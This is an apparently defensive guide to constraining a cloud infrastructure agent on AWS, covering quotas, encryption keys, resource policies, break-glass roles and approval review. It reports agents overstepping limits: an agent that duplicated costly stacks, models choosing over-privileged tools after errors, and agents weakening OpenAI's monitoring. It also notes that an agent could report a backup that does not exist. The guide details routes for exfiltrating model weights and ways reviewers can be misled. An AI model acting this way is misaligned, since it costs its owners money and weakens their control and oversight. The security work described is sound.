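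According to InfoQ, the agent had full access to AWS. It decided to scan the network at 20 Gbps with spare capacity in case of failure, and started five m8g.12xlarge machines with 48 vCPUs each, along with load balancers and Lambda functions. It then repeatedly reapplied its CloudFormation template, which duplicated the whole stack. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

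With a quota of 64 vCPUs in the region, AWS would have allowed the first machine and refused the second, because two of them need 96. By default, CloudFormation deletes what it has created when a new stack fails, so the agent might have ended up with no machines. The new-account default of 5 would have blocked even the first machine. The account's actual quota was much higher, and was at least 240 if all five machines ran in one region.

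The quota might not have saved the whole $6,531.30, because load balancers, functions and network traffic don't count towards it. InfoQ doesn't break down the bill. The agent could also have put one machine in each of five regions, since 48 is below the limit of 64 in each one. An agent might well do that without bad intentions, if it reads the error message and tries to finish its task. The machine-type rule in the company's SCP would have blocked the launches in every region.

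### Who can raise a quota

The DN42 agent could also have asked for a higher quota. When a launch fails because the quota is full, AWS returns an InstanceLimitExceeded error. AWS's help page *How do I troubleshoot InstanceLimitExceeded errors* explains how to request an increase, so an agent that looks up the error will find instructions for raising its own limit. The request may well succeed. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends only larger ones to its support staff.

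The coding tool Cursor had a similar weakness. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that a developer at the security company OX Security used up the firm's monthly Cursor budget in hours, then found that he could raise the limit to over $1 million without being an administrator. The administrator received no notification.

The owner should therefore withhold the right to request a quota increase from the agent. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Service Quotas* lists several permissions relevant to such requests. The owner should also withhold the right to open ordinary support cases, because AWS's *Request a service quota increase* shows that a case can include a quota request.

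| Permission | What it would let the agent do |
|---|---|
| servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease | Request a higher quota |
| servicequotas:StartAutoManagement and UpdateAutoManagement | Turn on automatic requests, or change their settings |
| servicequotas:PutServiceQuotaIncreaseRequestIntoTemplate and AssociateServiceQuotaTemplate | Arrange higher quotas for accounts that the organisation creates later |
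| servicequotas:CreateSupportCase and support:CreateCase | Take a request to AWS's staff |

The company's agent currently has none of these permissions, but an administrator role would. The SCP for the agent's account should deny them to everyone in the account, and its services rule already does so if the list of permitted services leaves out Service Quotas and AWS Support. This is inconvenient when the cluster outgrows its quota, because an administrator of the organisation has to lift the denial temporarily, and an increase can take a couple of days to take effect.

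### Quotas that rise by themselves

EC2 also raises its quotas automatically as an account uses more. No principal requests the increase, so a permission rule can't block it. AWS's guides don't specify how much use leads to an increase or how large the increase will be. An agent that kept the cluster close to its limit for weeks might get a higher limit without anyone deciding to raise it.

Lowering a quota takes more effort than raising it, because Service Quotas only accepts requests for increases and a customer who wants a decrease has to open a support case. This is another reason to give the agent a new account, which starts with low quotas. The company can request a quota of 64 once, in Frankfurt, and check each month that it hasn't changed.

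Automatic Management is a separate, optional feature that covers more services. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes two modes. Notify Only warns the owner when use reaches 80% and 95% of a quota. Under Notify and Auto-Adjust, AWS requests an increase on the customer's behalf at those thresholds and sends no warning at 80%, so the owner might first learn of an agent's heavy use after AWS has already raised the quota.

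AWS released automatic quota adjustment on 25 November 2025 (AWS, 2025). Only some quotas support it, and AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* warns that approval isn't guaranteed. The feature failed in the one independent trial, described in *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* (Wittig, 2026). Wittig created 50 interfaces in AppSync, a service for connecting applications to data, to reach the quota, but AWS did not raise it. AWS may have fixed the feature since this single test, so an owner shouldn't count on it failing.

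Wittig also found that AWS took one to three hours to detect that an account had reached a quota, although AWS says notifications typically arrive within an hour. Either delay is too long for the warnings to stop a burst of launches, but the quota itself applies immediately.

AWS recommends automating quota increases for critical systems, but *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* tells customers to test this carefully because it risks a "growth feedback loop". An agent like the one on DN42 could start such a loop, since each increase would make room for another copy of its stack. The company should therefore choose Notify Only for the agent's account. Google Cloud's quota adjuster is comparable, and the same advice applies.

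### Where quotas don't help

If the agent stays in the shared account, the account's quotas have to be large enough for everyone else's work. The company's model needs two p5.48xlarge machines, which use 384 vCPUs of the GPU quota. The company also needs room for a third machine so that it can start a replacement before removing a failing one, which raises the required quota to 576 vCPUs. When no machine is being replaced, the agent can use the spare 192 vCPUs to start a third machine, which has enough GPU memory to run a compressed version of the model.

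An agent can also do harm by using up the quota. If it takes the spare 192 vCPUs, the company can't start its replacement machine. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* warns that reaching a quota can disrupt a service, for example when a scaling group tries to grow during heavy traffic. The agent could use up the quota without launching a machine, because EC2 also counts reserved capacity that no machine is using. AWS advises customers to set quotas high enough for traffic peaks and failures, which helps availability but leaves more for the agent to take. In a separate account, the company can keep the GPU quota at 0, and the agent can use up only the test cluster's share.

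Even a very low quota leaves room for a small machine. The new-account default of 5 vCPUs allows two m7i.large machines, which have two vCPUs each. One such machine is enough to keep a program running after the agent's session ends, or to send prompts to a model hosted elsewhere. Stopped machines don't count toward the quota, so it doesn't limit how many of them an agent could keep or how much data their disks hold.

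Quotas are least effective at protecting the weights, because the agent can have AWS copy them without launching a machine. AWS also has quotas on snapshots, but even one snapshot would be enough to copy the weights, and a quota of zero would stop the agent from making backups, which is its job.

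## Encryption keys and resource rules that make a copy unusable elsewhere

Encryption can make a snapshot of the weights useless, because reading an encrypted copy takes a second permission, which the company can withhold.

### Permission to copy and permission to decrypt

The AWS Key Management Service (KMS) keeps encryption keys, called KMS keys, inside its own hardware and uses them on request. For each encrypted disk, KMS generates a data key to encrypt the disk, then encrypts that data key with a KMS key. AWS stores the encrypted data key with the disk. When someone attaches the disk to a machine, AWS sends the encrypted data key to KMS for decryption, and the request fails if the caller lacks permission to use the KMS key.

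Files in S3 can have the same protection. If the company encrypts the weight file with its own KMS key, the agent needs permission to use that key, as well as permission to read the bucket, to get the weights. The agent currently has both permissions, because it can read every bucket and use every key in the account.

An owner can have AWS encrypt all new disks and snapshot copies in a region, but this setting doesn't change existing disks. To encrypt a serving machine's existing unencrypted disk, the owner has to replace it with an encrypted copy.

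### Following one snapshot

Suppose the serving machines' disks are encrypted with a key the company created. The table traces a snapshot of one disk from the agent to an outside account.

| Step | Cloud permission | Permission on the company's key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the snapshot | CreateSnapshot | AWS lists none for this step alone. The snapshot stays encrypted under the disk's key |
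| The agent makes a disk from it and mounts the disk in the same account | CreateVolume and AttachVolume | GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext to create the disk, then CreateGrant and Decrypt to attach it |
| The agent copies it to another region or another key | CopySnapshot | DescribeKey, CreateGrant, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext, ReEncrypt and Decrypt |
| The agent shares it with an outside account | ModifySnapshotAttribute | PutKeyPolicy or CreateGrant, to let the outsider use the key |
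| The outsider copies it | CopySnapshot, in the outsider's account | The same six as for the agent's copy |
| The outsider mounts the copy | CreateVolume and AttachVolume, in the outsider's account | None, if the outsider encrypted the copy under another key |

The company should assume that the agent will succeed in sharing the snapshot, and should prevent it from sharing the encryption key so that the outsider cannot read the data. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* lists the six permissions that the recipient needs.

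The case in the last row limits what the company can do afterwards. AWS's *Use Amazon EBS snapshots that are shared with you* tells recipients to copy an encrypted snapshot under their own key before using it. Elsewhere AWS explains that this protects them if the owner withdraws access. Once an outsider has made such a copy, disabling the company's own key does not affect it. As with shared disks, CloudTrail's SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated event comes too late to prevent the copy.

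Replacing keys, as OpenAI began to do with its checkpoints in July 2026, helps against copies that still depend on the old key. KMS's automatic rotation doesn't, because AWS keeps the older key material so that existing data stays readable, and anyone still allowed to use the key can read an old copy too. The company has to re-encrypt its own files under a new key and then disable the old one.

Disabling a key takes effect almost immediately, while deleting one takes at least seven days. Neither stops a machine that is already running. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, the decrypted data key stays in memory for as long as the disk is attached. The company's serving machines would keep running, but the company couldn't start a replacement from the same encrypted disk.

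### Who controls the key

AWS offers three kinds of key, and only one lets the company decide who may use it.

| | Customer-managed key | AWS-managed key | AWS-owned key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes its policy | The company | AWS; the company can read it | AWS; the company cannot see it |
| Record of its use | CloudTrail | CloudTrail | None that the company can see |
| Use from another account | If the company allows it | Not possible | AWS arranges it where a service supports sharing |
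| Cost | A monthly fee and a charge for use | A charge for use, which some services pay | None |

The default key for disks is AWS-managed. According to AWS, the key's policy lets every principal in the account that is authorised to use the disk service use the key, so it does not separate the agent from the serving machines' disks. AWS does not allow a snapshot encrypted under this key to be shared directly, but the owner can copy the snapshot under a customer-managed key and share the copy, according to AWS's support site, re:Post. An agent with permission to copy snapshots and use both keys could do the same.

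AWS recommends customer-managed keys where detailed control matters most, as it does for weights. It generally advises customers to keep each key in the account that uses it, but for weights a separate key account is worth the extra work, because an administrator of the serving account then can't rewrite the key's policy. That administrator could still act through any role that the policy gives access to the key.

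A company can protect old checkpoints more strongly by generating the key material itself and importing it into KMS. It can then delete the material from AWS immediately, which makes the stored files unreadable to everyone, including administrators, until someone imports the same material again.

### The key permissions that ordinary backups need

Removing all of the agent's encryption key permissions would stop it from doing its job. The test cluster's disks are encrypted, so launching a machine, restoring a backup and copying a backup to another region all require a key. If the caller can't use the key, a snapshot copy "fails silently" and gives the reason only in its status message, so an agent that doesn't check the status could report a backup that doesn't exist.

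The company should give the test cluster its own key and allow the agent to use no other:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "UseClusterKeyThroughEC2",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "kms:DescribeKey",
        "kms:GenerateDataKey*",
        "kms:ReEncrypt*",
        "kms:Decrypt"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:eu-central-1:111122223333:key/CLUSTER-KEY-ID",
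      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "kms:ViaService": "ec2.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "GrantsOnlyForAWSServices",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "kms:CreateGrant",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:eu-central-1:111122223333:key/CLUSTER-KEY-ID",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "kms:GrantIsForAWSResource": "true" }
      }
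    }
  ]
}
```

The first condition lets the agent use the key only through EC2's disk operations, so it can't call KMS directly to decrypt data. The restriction to one key protects the weights, since the first condition alone would still let the agent copy a serving machine's snapshot through EC2.

The second rule allows a grant only when an AWS service creates it on the caller's behalf, which AWS's *Requirements for Amazon EBS encryption* recommends. A grant is a permission to use one key, and a principal can create one without editing the key's policy. AWS services create grants constantly, for example when someone attaches an encrypted disk. AWS warns that permission to create grants is about as sensitive as permission to rewrite the key's policy. A principal with an unrestricted CreateGrant permission can give an outside account access to the key, and it can grant permissions, such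 as Decrypt, that it doesn't have itself. The grant lasts until somebody deletes it, so it can remain in force after the agent's session ends.

A policy can restrict the key more narrowly, to a list of disks, because AWS includes the disk's identifier in its requests to KMS. But somebody would have to keep updating the list, because the cluster's disks change every day and copied snapshots carry a snapshot identifier instead. The identifier is more useful in the log, where it shows which disk each use of the key involved.

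Only the serving machines' role and the people who maintain the model should be able to use the key that encrypts the weights. The key's policy should also explicitly deny use by the agent's role, since an explicit denial overrides any grant. Auditors have to list the key's grants as well as read its policy.

### Callers from outside the organisation

The company's SCP doesn't bind an outsider who already has access, such as a partner to whom a colleague opened the weights bucket by mistake. A resource control policy (RCP) does, because it applies to the resource, whoever calls. AWS checks it even if the bucket's own policy grants everyone full access, and an administrator of the account that owns the bucket can't remove it. The company could attach this one to the account that holds the weights:

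```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DenyCallersOutsideTheOrganisation",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:*", "kms:*", "ecr:*"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
          "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "${aws:ResourceOrgID}"
        },
        "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
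      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The rule denies access to files, keys and container images unless the caller belongs to the same organisation as the resource, so it also blocks callers with no organisation. The second condition exempts AWS's own services, which need access for tasks such as delivering logs.

The RCP that AWS applies to its new project accounts is similar, but it applies only when the caller has an identity. It therefore doesn't block anonymous reads of a public bucket, though S3's own block on public access does. AWS's version has a second rule, worth copying, that stops outsiders from reaching a resource by getting an AWS service to act for them.

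When AWS launched resource control policies (RCPs), they covered five services: S3, KMS, the Security Token Service, Secrets Manager and the message queue SQS. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* now lists 62. The list may differ in other regions, so owners there would need to check their own.

| Area | Services that RCPs cover |
|---|---|
| Storage, databases and search | S3, DynamoDB, DynamoDB Accelerator, Aurora DSQL, MemoryDB, Timestream for InfluxDB, Cloud Directory, CloudSearch, OpenSearch Service, OpenSearch Serverless, Kendra |
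| Keys, secrets and identity | KMS, Secrets Manager, Security Token Service, Sign-In, IAM Roles Anywhere, Cognito identity pools, Cognito user pools, Private CA Connector for Active Directory |
| Software and containers | Elastic Container Registry and its public version, CodeArtifact, CodeBuild, CodeCommit, CodePipeline, AppConfig |
| Operations | EC2 Auto Scaling, AWS Auto Scaling, Cloud Map, Compute Optimizer, Fault Injection Service, Resource Groups, Health, Support, User Notifications |
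| Logs and monitoring | CloudWatch Logs, CloudTrail Data Service, X-Ray, Network Synthetic Monitor |
| Messages and data transfer | SQS, EventBridge, Data Firehose, Simple Workflow Service, Transfer Family, Kinesis Video Streams |
| Ready-made AI services | Comprehend, Comprehend Medical, Personalize, Polly, Textract, Transcribe, Translate |
| Network protection | CloudFront, WAF, Firewall Manager, Inspector Scan |
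| Costs | Budgets, Cost Optimization Hub, Pricing Calculator |
| Desktops and games | AppStream, WorkSpaces, GameLift Servers |

RCPs don't cover EC2 or its disk service, so they can't block an outsider's request for a shared snapshot. If the snapshot is encrypted under a customer-managed key, an RCP can still block the outsider from using that key, but it can't protect an unencrypted snapshot. RCPs also don't cover SageMaker or AWS's shared file systems, so protecting weights stored there depends on their encryption keys too.

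RCPs don't cover resources in the management account, AWS-managed keys, or calls by service-linked roles. An RCP can also block a legitimate partner's access, so it needs the same gradual testing as an SCP.

### Public snapshots

Anyone with an AWS account can copy a public snapshot, but AWS allows only unencrypted snapshots to become public. AWS's *Block public access for Amazon EBS snapshots* describes a free setting that stops everyone in an account, including administrators, from sharing snapshots publicly. One mode blocks only new public sharing, and the other also hides snapshots that are already public. Hidden snapshots become public again if somebody turns the setting off, so the company should also remove their public permissions.

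The setting applies to each region separately. It doesn't stop private sharing with a named account, so the SCP must block that. It also doesn't stop anyone from publishing a disk image, from which others can make disks, but AWS has a separate setting to block this. The company can apply both settings through a declarative policy, which covers the whole organisation and can't be changed from within the account.

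### Closing the other routes out

An RCP controls outsiders' access to the company's resources. Data can also leave when a company identity writes to an outsider's resource, and AWS states that the company's RCP doesn't apply to that resource. AWS therefore recommends putting a data perimeter around agents, a set of rules that together allow only trusted identities to use trusted resources from expected networks.

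| Whose identity | Whose resource | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's | The company's | A partner reads a bucket that someone opened by mistake | An RCP or the bucket's policy |
| The company's | An outsider's | The agent copies the weights into an outside bucket | An SCP that refuses resources outside the organisation |
| An outsider's, used on a company machine | An outsider's | A program on a serving machine uploads the weights with someone else's credentials | A network endpoint policy, if the machine has no other way out |
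| The company's, used from elsewhere | The company's | Someone uses a stolen credential | A rule that accepts requests only from the company's networks |

The third case needs a network control because neither the identity nor the destination belongs to the company. A VPC endpoint is a private connection from the company's network to an AWS service, and its policy can limit which identities can use the connection and which resources they can reach through it. The policy has no effect on a copy that the agent requests from outside that network.

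The last case includes signed web addresses, S3's counterpart to Azure's shared access signatures. AWS treats a fetch through one as the signer's own request, so it passes the organisation test. A network rule like the one Anthropic uses for its sensitive resources blocks it. When such a rule covers keys, whether in an SCP or a key policy, it needs one exception, for the internal role that EC2 gives each machine to open its encrypted disks. Without that exception, the rule can stop machines from launching.

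Google Cloud combines much of this in VPC Service Controls. An administrator sets a perimeter around a group of projects, and Google blocks requests that cross it to reach supported services, even when the caller has permission. Azure's nearest equivalent is the network security perimeter, which groups resources such as storage accounts and key vaults and restricts traffic in and out. On either cloud, the owner has to check that the perimeter supports every service that holds weights.

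### Weights on a running machine

A serving machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. AWS decrypts the disk transparently, so any program on the machine with permission to read the file can read the decrypted weights. An agent that can run commands on that machine needs no key permission of its own. An agent that can pass the serving machines' role to a new machine doesn't need one either, because the key's policy has to allow that role. The limits on PassRole and on logins therefore protect the weights as much as the key does.

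Confidential computing keeps a machine's memory encrypted or isolated while programs use it, which protects it from the cloud provider's staff and from other software on the same host. By itself, it does not protect against an agent running inside the machine, which can read memory like any other program there.

Attestation, a related feature, is more useful here. The hardware produces a signed measurement of the software a machine started with, and the key service releases a key only if the measurement matches an approved one. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company now called Irregular, describes how to protect weights and users' data this way. AWS introduced attestation for EC2 machines, including GPU types, that year.

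With attestation, the serving role alone would no longer be enough to get the key. If the agent launched a different image under that role, the measurement wouldn't match and KMS would withhold the key. The company could also keep the weights encrypted inside the disk and decrypt them only in memory, so the file would still be encrypted even if someone could open a snapshot of the disk.

This works only if the approved image gives the agent no way in. An approved image that allows remote logins still passes the check, and the agent can log in afterwards. The company would have to remove logins and shells from the serving image, which makes faults harder to diagnose. It would also have to approve a new measurement with every software update. A flaw in the serving program could still expose the weights.

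Physical attacks can also defeat attestation. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted keys that let them forge attestations for Intel and AMD's systems, and they also undermined Nvidia's confidential GPUs. An agent that works through cloud APIs can't attach such a device, but someone who owns a suitable server can. A key service should therefore release the weights key only to machines in the company's own accounts and refuse all others, even if their attestations look valid.

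## Separate break-glass roles for rare powers

Someone at the company will occasionally have to raise a quota, share a snapshot or give a new program access to a key. Each of these actions loosens a limit on the agent. An infrastructure agent rarely needs any of the five powers below.

| Power | When the company might need it | What the agent could do if it always had it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising quotas | The test cluster outgrows 64 vCPUs | Run more machines than anyone planned for |
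| Sharing snapshots | A contractor needs a test disk to reproduce a fault | Give an outside account a disk to copy |
| Granting key access | A new backup program has to read encrypted disks | Make an encrypted copy readable elsewhere |
| Editing policies | The agent's job changes | Widen its own role or remove its permission boundary |
| Turning off logs | The company moves its logs to another account | Leave no record of its later calls |

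The company should put these powers in break-glass roles, which are separate roles that normally go unused. A permission in the agent's own role is available all the time, including when the agent has misread its task or is following instructions that an attacker planted. Alarms also work better on break-glass roles because security staff can look into every use, whereas an alarm on the agent's everyday role would go off all day.

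Separating the roles achieves little if the agent can assume the break-glass role, because the agent then needs only one more call to get the rare powers. The role's trust policy should therefore exclude the agent's role and the roles of the machines the agent launches. It should also exclude EC2 and other services that run code, because otherwise an agent with a broad PassRole permission could start a machine with the break-glass role attached.

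Each power needs its own role. If one role could both share snapshots and grant key access, a single approval could release the weights. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* describes a way to keep such roles narrow. Staff with administrator rights run the procedure once in a non-production account, then generate a policy from the CloudTrail logs that allows only the actions they used.

### Do agents choose the lesser power?

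An owner could instead leave these powers in the agent's role and tell the agent to use them only as a last resort. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents show that restraint. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task that any of six simulated tools could complete. Three of the tools had ordinary permissions and three had more power than the task needed. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

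An agent failed a scenario if it used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models failed more than 30% of scenarios. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For most models, infrastructure tasks had among the highest failure rates, and DeepSeek-v3.2 failed 46.4% of them.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Infrastructure agents often run into errors, so this is a concern for any agent that holds rare powers in reserve.

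Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One such method made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a standard test of harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at these choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, but that is still far too high for an agent that can share snapshots.

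The percentages show that many models, given a choice, don't keep to the smaller permission. They don't predict how often the company's agent would misuse a power, because the scenarios never required the powerful tool and real tasks are less clear-cut. Agents can also misinterpret ordinary instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026).

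### One request, step by step

Suppose a contractor needs a copy of one test disk. The SCP for the agent's account blocks snapshot sharing by every role except the company's sharing role, and it stops anyone in the account from creating or changing that role. A sharing request goes through six steps.

1. **Request.** The agent fills in a form with the action, the snapshot, the receiving account, the purpose and the ticket in which a member of staff asked for the copy. Submitting the form is all the agent can do.
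2. **Approval.** A program outside the agent's control looks up which disk the snapshot came from and which account would receive it. A member of staff sees those facts and approves that one operation.
3. **Credential.** The program assumes the sharing role for 15 minutes, with a session policy that allows only this action on this snapshot. It makes the call itself, with the approved account number, and the agent never receives the credential.
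4. **Alarm.** The use of the role alerts the security staff, who match it to the open request. If there is no request, they treat it as an intrusion.
5. **Expiry.** The credential stops working by itself. Another share needs another request.
6. **Review.** The next day, someone other than the approver compares CloudTrail's record with what was approved.

The credential expires automatically, but changes made with it, such as a shared snapshot or a raised quota, remain in place. The request should therefore include an end date, and the program should stop sharing the snapshot on that date. The contractor may have copied the disk by then, so most of the protection has to come from the approval. The contractor also needs access to the disk's key, which requires a separate approval under a different role.

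AWS recommends the same general sequence for people who need temporary extra rights. It advises against adding a policy to someone's existing role and removing it later, because the policy may never be removed and it becomes unclear what access the person had at a given moment.

The approval has to name the operation because a general approval soon covers actions the approver never considered. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should decide whether to allow each action when the agent calls the tool, and be able to trace the action to a person who delegated it. "Approve snapshot sharing for the afternoon" would fail that test, since the agent could share a serving machine's disk an hour later without a new decision.

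### What each cloud provides

On AWS, the company has to connect its own request system to the roles. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager and Azure's Privileged Identity Management handle requests, approvals and expiry.

| | Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Azure Privileged Identity Management |
|---|---|---|
| What a requester gets | One or more roles for a limited time, on a chosen scope | One role for a limited time, on a chosen scope |
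| Approval | Optional, with up to two levels and up to five approvals at each | Optional; Microsoft advises naming at least two approvers |
| Unanswered request | Expires after 24 hours, or at the scheduled start | Expires after 24 hours, which the customer can't change |
| End of access | The service removes the role | The service removes the role within seconds, though an application may remember the old access for longer |
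| Can an agent make a request? | Yes | In preview, with an E7 licence |

The Google Cloud details come from its *Privileged Access Manager overview*, and the Azure details come from Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* and *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. Some of Microsoft's guidance is older than the agent preview. On one page, Microsoft rules out requests by applications and other software identities because they can't perform the activation steps.

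Both services grant a role, so the requester can do anything the role allows within the chosen scope until the grant ends. This is looser than approving one operation, though a custom role with a single permission narrows it a good deal. For the strictest control, the company can make its own program the requester, as in the AWS example, so that the agent never holds the role.

Approval is optional on both clouds, so the company has to turn it on for these five powers. Google Cloud suggests letting agents "self-elevate" for automated tasks instead of giving them permanent roles. This shortens how long a stolen credential is dangerous, but the agent still decides when to give itself the power. Google Cloud also lets agents act as approvers. An agent can usefully check that a ticket exists, but if it were the only approver, no person would have agreed to the operation.

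### Emergency access for people

Cloud providers' advice on break-glass access mostly addresses a different problem, which is staff being unable to sign in. AWS's *Break glass access* lists cases such as the failure of the identity provider, the system through which employees normally sign in. Such a failure also locks out the people who could fix it.

Emergency access has to work when other systems don't. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends an account used only for emergencies, with roles created in advance because the control plane may be unavailable when they are needed. Often one trusted person has the password and another has the hardware key that completes the sign-in, so neither can sign in alone. AWS also recommends testing the process regularly. According to AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, a payment technology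 company tested its emergency access across more than 50 accounts before moving its Kubernetes clusters to a new organisation, and the move locked nobody out.

No agent should be able to use a break-glass role. AWS says that these emergency roles may have to bypass SCPs, and their users start from the management account, where SCPs don't apply. An agent that gained access to such a role would be free of nearly every limit the company has set.

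| | Emergency access for people | On-demand elevation for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Restoring control when normal access fails | A rare but foreseeable operation |
| Powers | Broad, because nobody knows what will break | One named operation |
| If the approval system is down | Still works | The agent waits |
| Who holds the credential | A named member of staff | The program that makes the call |

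AWS warns that staff start using emergency access for ordinary changes when that is easier than following the proper process. A company can discourage this by making ordinary requests quick and following up on every alarm from the emergency account.

### Elastic least privilege

The process above suits operations that come up a few times a year, but it would be tiresome for moderately powerful ones that an agent needs every week, such as copying a test backup to a second region. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a scheme for such operations. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills over time, and an independent issuer takes the permissions back when the loan expires or the budget runs out.

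The scheme also has a ceiling that applies regardless of budget. In the main example, the ceiling forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things outside. Sensitive data the agent has read still counts after it gives up the permission to read it, because the agent may retain it.

The cost of borrowed permissions, in units per minute, is

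cost = s × Σ (h × w)

Here, w is the power of each permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the session approaches the ceiling, from 1.5 when the session has one of the three forbidden properties to 3 when it has two.

A coding agent that has read public comments, which are untrusted input, uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute when it borrows the right to read a public project's code. Borrowing both read and write access uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public project is also a way to send data out. In the paper's simulation, an agent that reads first, borrows write access only for the repair and then returns both permissions uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

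In a second simulation, an agent assigned to summarise comments receives planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private projects before its budget runs out, and the ceiling blocks publication. The owner receives one request covering 22 private projects, which is hard to mistake for part of summarising comments. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown how the scheme performs with real agents.

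The guarantees hold only if all of the agent's access goes through the issuer, the same condition that Zhu and Wang's broker needs. They limit how long an agent holds a power, but a disclosure can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore say that powers whose misuse can't be undone belong behind the ceiling or need approval for each use. Snapshot sharing and key grants clearly qualify.

The scheme also shows the agent how much of its budget each choice would use, in the hope that it will pick the one that uses less. In a companion study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea without a budget. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios in which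 the agent used a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%.

Most of that gain was only a delay. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, met an error each time and then used a powerful tool anyway, so the share of scenarios in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. An added instruction to prefer the least privilege lowered that share to 39.3%. Labels and instructions are easy to add and worth having, but at that rate they can't replace keeping rare powers in a role the agent can't assume.

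Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without labels or instructions. The study counts these stopped runs as incomplete, but where an agent can ask a person for a rare power, its owner wants it to stop and report.

### Fatigue, delay and vague requests

People who have to approve many requests stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some people even switch the prompts off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had set its coding agent, Codex, to run any command beginning with "python" without asking.

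This is a serious objection to requiring approval for everyday actions, but a much weaker one to requiring it for five rare ones. If the company's agent requests a rare power twice a month, an approver has time to read each request properly. More frequent requests suggest that the agent's job has changed or that something is wrong, and the company should find out which before approving more.

The delay caused by waiting for approval is a harder problem. A request made at night may wait until morning, and on Google Cloud or Azure it expires after a day if nobody approves it. AWS recommends secondary approvers and a process that works outside business hours, which requires an on-call rota. For planned work, Google Cloud lets requesters ask up to seven days ahead. In an outage, a person can use emergency access while the agent waits. A night's delay matters little for a test cluster, but an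 agent that keeps customer-facing machines running may need advance approval with tight limits, such as one quota increase of a fixed size.

Requests can also be too vague to judge, such as "Needs temporary access to fix backups." The company's form helps by requiring an exact operation and a ticket. But an agent can easily write a convincing reason, and one under an attacker's control will write whatever helps the attacker. The approver should therefore rely on facts the program has looked up and treat the agent's explanation as a claim to check. A request to snapshot a serving machine's disk would stand out whatever reason the agent gave.

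### Review by a second model

OpenAI addresses fatigue by having a second model review the requests. Codex normally works in a sandbox, and the reviewer approves or denies any action it tries to take outside. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, people would have had to review all 720 requests.

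The reviewer is convenient, but its safety record is mixed. It caught 90.3% of artificial test cases of overeager behaviour, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of the main kinds of planted instruction, but overeager behaviour is closer to the risk that a rare power poses to the company. If each bad request had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, an agent that made three would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI reduces this risk by stopping the agent after repeated denials.

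Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer doesn't guarantee security. Testers misled it, and it receives only the actions an agent sends for review, so it isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI has a separate monitor that reads the whole course of an agent's work, which may reveal a plan that no single request would. The monitor can also pause the work.

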